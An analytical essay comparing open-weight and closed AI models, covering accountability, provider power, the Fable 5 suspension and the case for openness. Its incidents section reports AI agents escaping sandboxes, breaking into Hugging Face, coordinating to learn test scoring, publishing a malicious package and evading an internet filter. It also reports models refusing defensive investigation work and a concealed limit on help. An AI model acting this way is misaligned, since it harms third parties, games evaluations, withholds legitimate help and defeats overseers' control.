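# Do open, locally run AI models reduce or increase the risk from a few closed developers?

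## What is the question, and what do open, closed and local mean?

A handful of companies have the most capable AI language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, usually by subscription or by the amount of text processed. They also test those models for dangerous abilities themselves, largely against thresholds they set. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model comes close to the best American models in the company's own tests.

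People disagree about which practice is more dangerous. Supporters of downloadable models worry about a few companies controlling something that everyone else has to rent. Their opponents worry that anyone could get a capable model, and that nobody could watch what they do with it or take it back. Others think laws and outside inspection matter more than how a model is released. Much of the disagreement depends on what a person gets by downloading a model and what its maker gives up.

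### What happens when a model answers

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts well what comes next. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, stored in a file of roughly 1.4 terabytes, or about half a byte per weight, according to Digital Trends in *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. To run the model, a separate and much shorter program has to load the file and do the arithmetic.

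A hospital might use a model to turn a doctor's notes into a discharge letter. The hospital's software sends the notes to the code that runs the model, with an instruction to summarise them for the patient's family doctor. That code cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, converts them to numbers and combines those with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. This produces a score for every token that might come next. The code picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the letter is complete, and the weights stay the same throughout.

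The person or company whose computer runs the code can also add monitoring and controls around that loop. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, lists the places where an operator can step in: the hardware, the user's behaviour over time, the text going in and coming out, and the model's internal calculations. At any of these, the operator can keep a log, block or rewrite a passage, flag an account or shut the system down.

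If the hospital uses a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer, the loop runs on servers that the provider controls, so the notes leave the hospital. The provider sets the price, decides what the filters block, keeps whatever logs the contract allows and chooses when to replace the model with a newer one. Access is metered, and the provider can withdraw it. The technology newsletter article *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* describes an ordinary case in which Anthropic retired two of its Claude models, and every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working.

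An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, gives the hospital two more options. The first is to use the model on another company's servers. Any company with the machines can host public weights and charge for their use, as the Manhattan Institute points out in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The think tank, which campaigns for more American open releases, names Amazon, Microsoft and the specialist firms Together AI and Fireworks as hosts. The host sees the notes and can log or filter them much as the developer of a closed model would, but the hospital can switch to another host and get the same model. The second option is to rent a bare machine and load the weights itself. The hospital then chooses the version and the filters, though the machine's owner can still turn it off.

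The hospital can instead run the model on its own computers, as a local model. The notes then stay in the building, the version changes only when the hospital changes it, and no outsider sees or refuses a request. The hospital also takes on every job the provider used to do. If researchers find a flaw in a closed model, the provider can fix it for all customers at once, but Bengio and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install the fix.

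A model's size limits who has this third option. Kimi K3 needs a server with several specialised processors, which is far more than an ordinary PC has. Much smaller models can run on a phone. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model stored on the phone. "Open" and "local" are therefore separate properties, and many people who use open-weight models never run one locally.

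### Degrees of openness

Models can be more or less open. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels, from a model that no outsider can access to one whose developer has published everything without restrictions on use. Most of the argument is about three of these levels.

| | Closed model behind a paid interface | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current example | Anthropic's Claude Fable models | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 |
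| What an outsider can see | The answers, and whatever the developer chooses to publish about the model | The weights and the code to run them, but not the full training data or process | The weights, the training data and the training code |
| What an outsider can change | The instructions; with some closed models, limited extra training through the provider's interface | The weights themselves, including any safeguards that training put there | The same, plus the training recipe, for anyone with the computing power to repeat it |
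| What an outsider can keep | Past answers | A working copy, for good | A working copy and the means to rebuild it |

The models in the middle column are not open source by the usual standard, though they are often called that. Software is open source when people get its source code and broad freedom to use and modify it. For a model, the nearest equivalent of source code would include the training data and the code that processed it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and a longtime advocate of open source, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the description of its data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, asks for. Fully open models do exist. Besides OLMo, Mozilla mentions a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and training code.

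With the weights of Kimi K3, the hospital can test the model on its own cases as much as it likes without asking permission, but it cannot find out whether the training text included outdated dosing advice or leaked patient records. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A customer of a closed model knows no more about the training data and does not have the weights to test.

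Licences also complicate the meaning of "open", because a developer can release a model's weights but restrict their use. The Indian Express, in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, reported that businesses selling access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Meta attaches conditions to its Llama models too. These terms constrain organisations that follow the law, such as hospitals, but nothing in the model file enforces them, so a criminal with a copy can ignore them.

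The developer also cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the model from its pages, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual misusers, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep it and post it elsewhere. The hospital can therefore keep using its model whatever the supplier later decides, and so can everyone else who has a copy.

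### What accountability requires

Both camps claim that their arrangement is more accountable. The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He was writing about the European Union, but his terms are easy to apply here. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

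Bovens insists on the last part because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one, is the difference between answering to somebody and merely giving out information. The sanction can be something other than a fine, and it can come from a body other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who can only publish a finding may still get results because parliament acts on it. He also says that transparency is not enough, since publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it.

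Suppose one of the hospital's letters leaves out a penicillin allergy and the patient comes to harm. The hospital is clearly accountable, and a regulator or a court can demand an explanation and punish a bad one. If the regulator asks why the model dropped the allergy, a hospital with a closed model can do little except pass the question to its provider, which will answer as far as contract and law oblige it to. A hospital with a local model can learn more about the error by rerunning the same notes through the same weights, checking how often the error recurs, and giving the whole system to an independent expert. But if the cause lies in the training, the regulator will still need answers from the developer, and a developer that released its model for free on the internet may have no obligation to give them.

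Downloadable weights therefore help provide the information a forum needs, but they do not create the forum. A closed developer that tests its own model and publishes the score also gives the public information, but Bovens would not call that accountability unless some outside body could challenge the result and impose consequences. Open developers assess their own models too. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a 2025 opinion article, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe that OpenAI decided by its own internal standards that its downloadable gpt-oss model was safe to release, and that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with models of similar ability and no comparable evaluation.

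### Two risks that share the same controls

People in this dispute use the word "risk" for two different harms. One comes from whoever controls a model that many others depend on. If hospitals, ministries and newspapers all rely on one company's model, that company could raise its prices, cut off a customer or a country, read what people type, or bias the answers in its own favour. It could also make a mistake that affects everyone on the same day. The other harm comes from people misusing a capable model that anyone can run unsupervised. Nearly all users are harmless, but some will use it for fraud or computer break-ins, and the worst fear is that someone gets help with a biological weapon.

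*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, recognises risks both in releasing a model's weights and in keeping them private. Some models might enable serious misuse if their weights were public, even with safeguards. Others might concentrate a great deal of power, or hold back open science, if their weights stayed private. The agenda adds that some models could pose major risks either way, a possibility that tends to be left out of public debate.

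Reducing one risk can increase the other because the same controls serve both purposes. The log that exposes the hospital's notes to a provider would also let the provider see that a customer had been asking about nerve agents. The provider can cut off a criminal with the same switch that could cut off the hospital. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that log and that switch for everyone who runs a copy. An early overview of the debate by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traced both the benefits and the dangers of open models to the fact that anyone can access, inspect and alter the weights. A company that checks its customers' identities and refuses more kinds of request will probably prevent some harm, but the same steps give it more say over who may do what.

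This is a tendency, and either kind of model can both concentrate power and add to misuse. Attackers still get past the safeguards on closed models at a high rate, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a closed model can concentrate power and still give dangerous help. An open release may add to misuse without weakening the dominant firms' hold on the market if only a few firms own the computers that large models need. The balance also depends on how far open models trail closed ones (less than a year, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report*) and on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

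### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The argument began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that now looks weak. OpenAI held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version first, then larger ones, and the complete weights in November. It did not release another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

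Meta took the opposite course and did much to make open-weight language models popular with Llama in 2023. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give models away, and free models undercut rivals that sell access. Both sides already had their arguments by then, as statements collected by CSET show. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that the near-term dangers of proprietary AI far exceeded any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, granted that open release had usually done more good than harm, but argued that some highly capable models in the near future could be an exception.

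President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the US Commerce Department for its view on open weights. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reported in July 2024. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor the risks and to act as abilities grew. In its chapter on *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, NTIA expected open weights to help businesses that build on top of models, and mentioned that healthcare providers might want the control over sensitive data. But it doubted that open weights would much change the industry at the frontier, where the cost of computing keeps most competitors out.

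American companies dominated open releases when this debate started. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) tracked downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and found that US industry models once accounted for well over half. Since early 2025 the Chinese share has grown very quickly, led by DeepSeek and Alibaba. As a result, US policymakers had to consider what Americans should be allowed to download as well as what American firms should publish.

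The question became more urgent when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and released its weights ten days later. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". White House officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation, and of using restricted Nvidia hardware. The company had not publicly responded when the weights came out. Nvidia and Microsoft, which profit when more people run models, led an industry letter in favour of open weights, as Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The White House was leaning towards bans on particular Chinese models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

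It settled on a milder policy. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Победа открытых весов* ("The victory of open weights"), reported that the decision of 4 August imposed new testing rules only on closed frontier models and exempted all open models, including foreign ones. The tests therefore apply only to models that a developer can still withdraw after release.

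## What power do closed developers hold that outsiders cannot check?

The companies that face the new American tests also receive most of the money that businesses spend on language models. Three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of models through an API, which lets one firm's software send requests to a model on another firm's servers. In September, Hrant Kostanyan cited that figure in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) to argue that a few firms can set prices and dictate terms. He works for Reflection, an AI company that signed July's industry letter in favour of open weights.

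### The three largest providers

The figure comes from Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), an annual survey by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In November 2025 Menlo surveyed 495 people at American companies who buy AI or decide how to use it. They estimated what share of their AI work each model did. Menlo weighted the answers by business size, compared them with published financial figures and converted them into dollars. By that estimate, Anthropic had 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, while Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller providers shared the remaining 12%.

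The 88% therefore covers only companies in one country that already used AI, eight months before Kimi K3. It leaves out what people type into chatbots such as ChatGPT. It may also undercount open models, because it is an estimate of spending, and a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own server pays no per-token fees.

A survey for another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, instead ranked OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) reported the survey, which covered executives at 100 very large companies, in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. Each investor's survey ranked a company it had invested in first, though differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues left out start-ups that sell coding tools, and coding is where Anthropic is strongest.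 They also warn that they did not choose the companies at random. Both surveys have the same three providers at the top.

Few large customers depend on only one developer. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of companies were using or testing at least three families of models. The lead also changes quickly. OpenAI's share of the business market fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by mid-2025, according to *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), an earlier Menlo press release published by the National Law Review. But only 11% of teams had switched provider in the previous year, so much of the change probably came from new spending. A customer unhappy with one of the three developers can usually move to another, but that developer will also set the price, keep the logs and test its own model.

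### Who decides that a model is safe

A large developer normally writes its own safety policy to follow before releasing a powerful model. The policy names some dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computers, and sets the levels of each that would call for stronger safeguards. Employees test the new model against those levels. Outsiders may help with the testing, but the company's managers decide which safeguards are enough and whether to release the model. The company publishes its account of the tests in a document called a system card.

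A recent case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose thresholds come from the company's Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, the highest level for hacking, "Critical", means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. An internal advisory group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

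On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, and it stopped internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. On 1 September, in the post *Path to Astra*, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserves the full abilities for a small group of testers.

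OpenAI gave its own model the worst rating on the scale, which a company trying to hide danger would be unlikely to do. Whether the safeguards were good enough to release such a model was harder to judge, and the public had little to go on besides OpenAI's word. Britain's AI Security Institute did test a pre-release version. In a simulation with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, the model attacked a software supplier outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported those results on 28 September, more than three weeks after customers began getting access to the model.

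The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the score. In the system card for its June models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true, because a model can speed up experts without making anything new possible. But Anthropic both set the threshold that separates those cases and decided whether its own model had crossed it.

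A developer can also rewrite its own safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company could not make its models adequately safe. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy replaces the pledge with published safety plans and risk reports.

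One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But the pledge was worth little as a check, because it was supposed to hold even when stopping would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and the company could remove it without asking any outside body.

Anthropic campaigns for binding rules. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of computing power and letting governments block dangerous ones. Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University argue in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that such a rule would suit Anthropic commercially, because it already pays for extensive testing, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would face a large new cost. Both work in China,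 whose companies lead in open-weight models and would gain if the rule failed. They seem right about who would bear the cost, but a rule that favours one company can still make the public safer.

### What customers rent

The safety policy and the customer contract together cover most of what a provider can do. The contract's terms include price and supply. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, its August 2025 model, would stop answering API requests on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a technical site's digest of OpenAI's notices. Versions that customers had trained further on their own material stop on the same day. A hospital that had spent months adapting GPT-5 to its discharge letters would have to repeat the work on another model.

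The replacement may cost more or less. For GPT-5 mini, OpenAI recommends a successor that costs four times as much for input text and two and a half times as much for output text. It also sells a simpler model for less than GPT-5 mini used to cost. From 1 December, Google instead forwards requests for two of its older Gemini models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's software keeps running, but the answers and the bill change.

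Providers also decide what they record. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. The company said it needed the records to study and stop jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), and admitted that the rule had hurt customer goodwill. By September it was offering business users new privacy protections, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

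The strongest models are not for sale to everyone. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day, and they are the same model underneath. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against hacking and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for partners who look for software weaknesses to repair. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners. Anthropic kept the two tiers for its September models and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

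Giving a powerful hacking tool to defenders first makes sense, and a company cannot do that if it publishes the model's weights. But Anthropic decides which defenders get Mythos 5. A hospital that wants to use it to search its own network for security flaws has to persuade Anthropic to grant access. If Anthropic refuses, the hospital is left with a weaker model than some of the world's largest technology companies have.

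### The limit that customers could not see

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a restriction that, unlike a price or a refusal, customers could not see. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. In the 319-page system card for the new models, Anthropic added that Claude would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, for example with the systems used to train them or the design of AI chips. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced the passage on 10 June in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic said it worried that recent models can speed up the development of their successors, and that the people most willing to break its terms would benefit.

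A user who asked for such help would simply have got a worse answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic told WIRED that it would make the limits visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), who quoted the statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, pointed out that the restriction itself remained.

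Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to this decision in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He writes that the bad decision was less of a problem than Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it. He argues that a company that controls access to the best models may start to think of itself as the technology's governor. He accepts that advanced AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he wants a well-funded public research effort rather than openness regardless of the risks.

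The secrecy was more serious than the restriction itself, since businesses often refuse to supply competitors. A researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the provider has held it back, and a study that used Claude could have gone wrong for the same reason. The public found out because Anthropic disclosed the policy on page 13 of its document. Without that disclosure, customers would have had to infer the policy from slightly worse answers.

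### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The department used export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. According to a legal note on Mondaq, this was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

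The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, as Anthropic complained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that these flaws were minor, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would stop every developer from releasing anything.

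Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon, which resells Claude through its cloud business, had prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw, which the first statement did not mention. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit. One of them was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that foreigners could keep using throughout the ban.

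If those tests are right, the order kept very little from an attacker. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had a great deal at stake. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

The government's motives were no easier to judge. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was working for OpenAI by July, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about security,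 but called it "cartoonish" either way.

Others blamed Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, told Kahn's readers in effect that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count of how often the companies wrote about risk, regulation or restrictions. These topics accounted for about five in every thousand words that Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026, against 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive. The count cannot show why the Commerce Department acted, and Anthropic may have written more about risk because its models had more dangerous abilities.

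The two sides settled the matter in private. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

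Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research. It said government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

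Customers had no part in this. They lost a product on a Friday evening and got it back nineteen days later, with a cap on how much of their weekly allowance they could use on it. Some turned to open models in the meantime. Accountability in Bovens's sense starts with an explanation, and in June the penalty came before one. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with published reasons. The Commerce Department needed only one letter to make a model unavailable worldwide, which showed that anyone who can give a provider orders can use its power to shut off access.

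### OpenAI and Cursor

Providers also cut customers off for their own reasons. Cursor, a popular coding tool, lets programmers choose between models from several companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, agreed in June 2026 to buy the start-up behind Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed 12 November as the last day and said Cursor would get none of its new models before then.

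The contract allowed OpenAI to leave when Cursor changed owners, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI had some evidence, since Musk had admitted in court that his AI company xAI trained models on OpenAI's outputs, as Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) recounts. He made the admission in a lawsuit he brought against OpenAI and lost, so OpenAI and Cursor's new owner were rivals and recent opponents in court.

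Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). He added that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic promised to keep supplying Claude. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models through their own paid accounts, but not for features such as automatic completion or background agents.

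OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build. OpenAI will supply its GPT-6 models, including Astra, under stricter rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the price, as reported in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

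This dispute was milder than the June suspension. Cursor had eleven weeks' notice, a contract that set the terms, and other suppliers ready to take over. A smaller firm that had built everything on one provider's models would have been less able to wait for a better deal. Competition was also only a partial check, because OpenAI's rivals protected Cursor's users from the loss of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could still withhold its newest work from a competitor for three months.

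### When the developers' own models broke in

The incidents of summer 2026 were a harder test of the developers' control over their own systems. They involved agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little or no human direction at each step. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

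The victim therefore told the public about the attack before OpenAI had identified the culprit. A provider's logs are useful only if somebody reads them in time, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to make the connection, even though it owned the models and ran the test.

On 26 August METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI systems, published what it called a brief independent investigation. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a report the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It thought the main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked. METR could reconstruct this much because it could study the agents' behaviour and reasoning, which Hugging Face could not have seen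 from its side of the break-in.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests it had set up wrongly, the Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest tests took place in April, about three months before the public learned of them. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public code library, and the package had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

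Later that month OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer. It also reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

The agents in these cases belonged to companies that keep their weights private, not to criminals with downloaded models. Several of the models had not been released, so a check at release would have come too late. The public knows about the incidents because a victim noticed one and the developers reported the others. Without access to the companies' records, outsiders cannot find out how many more went unreported.

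### What a single switch can do

Supporters of closed models can answer that OpenAI has halted some of its own work. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After the incident of 20 September, it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

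These decisions were expensive and probably prevented some harm, but a developer of open models could have made them too. Moonshot can also stop a training run or keep a bad model to itself until it publishes the weights. After publication it can no longer act, while a closed developer can, which is a real advantage. Anthropic took Fable 5 away from every user in one evening. Within three weeks, it had built a filter against the Amazon technique and applied it to all of them.

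The advantage is greatest when a danger shows up only after release, which seems likely to happen often, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It depends on the provider noticing the problem and being willing to lose money over it. Anthropic thought the June jailbreak too minor to justify a recall, and it withdrew the model because the government left it no choice. OpenAI was slow to notice the problem in July but was willing to pause training in September. It said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which leaves the timing up to OpenAI.

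## Why might open models be the safer option?

Supporters of open-weight models do not want everyone to depend on decisions such as a pause that OpenAI can end when it chooses. Their best-known statement is the industry letter of 24 July 2026, published a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The signatories asked the US government not to restrict open-weight models. They admitted that a developer loses control of the weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, and that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

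### Who signed the letter

The first-day version of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, the French developer Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and Amazon and SpaceX also joined. The total was 235 on 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and had passed 270 a day later, according to Microsoft's later copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign.

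Most of the letter's main signatories gain when more people run open models. Nvidia sells the processors, Dell sells the servers, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers on which any model can run. Mistral and Reflection build open-weight models, and Hugging Face hosts them. Companies such as Box and Replit put other firms' models into their own products, so cheaper models lower their costs. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which did not sign on the first day, would benefit if Washington blocked Chinese rivals. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing later, since the letter does not commit anyone to publishing a model.

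In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the computer scientist Yoav Artzi complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. That seems fair, but it doesn't show which arguments are right.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days after the letter and agreed with much of it. He denied that his company had called for a ban on open-weight models. He accepted that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to settle such questions.

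### The argument in five premises

Supporters of openness seldom set out their whole case in one place. The rough outline below combines arguments from the letter and several essays.

1. Users can leave a provider. The signatories write that open weights keep customers from getting locked in to one company. Mozilla's chief technology officer makes this his main point. For Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, the important question for anyone building on a model is whether they could switch to a different one.
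2. Outsiders can inspect the model. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes open image models, argues in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that auditors and regulators can look for concealed faults before anyone relies on the model. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes a similar case about bias and censorship in *Open vs. Closed* (2025).
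3. Many models avoid a single point of failure. The signatories warn that a few closed models leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers, where one fault or one decision can affect everyone.
4. Defenders get the same tools as attackers. The signatories expect attackers to use advanced AI whatever the law says, so the people protecting hospitals and power stations need models of comparable ability.
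5. Competition limits any one firm's power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that preventing a mass concentration of power was the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Konwinski worries that the best scientists can now reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive companies. Databricks, which he co-founded, signed the letter.

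Supporters conclude from these premises that the world is safer with capable open models than with only a few closed ones. To justify this, they must show that the benefits of open release outweigh its drawbacks. Brooks himself accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an equally capable closed one, other things being equal. Somebody could agree that openness frees customers and spreads power, and still oppose it because they think it helps attackers much more than defenders.

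In one recent case, a defender needed an open model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help it investigate. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack in the same way as launching one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face earns its money from open models, so it had a reason to publicise this. Anthropic could also have solved the problem by giving the investigators a version with fewer restrictions, but an open model let them start work without waiting for Anthropic to decide. Judging whether defenders gain more than attackers overall requires evidence about misuse, and whether open release disperses power depends on who owns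 the computers. The claims about inspection and single points of failure can be tested more directly.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

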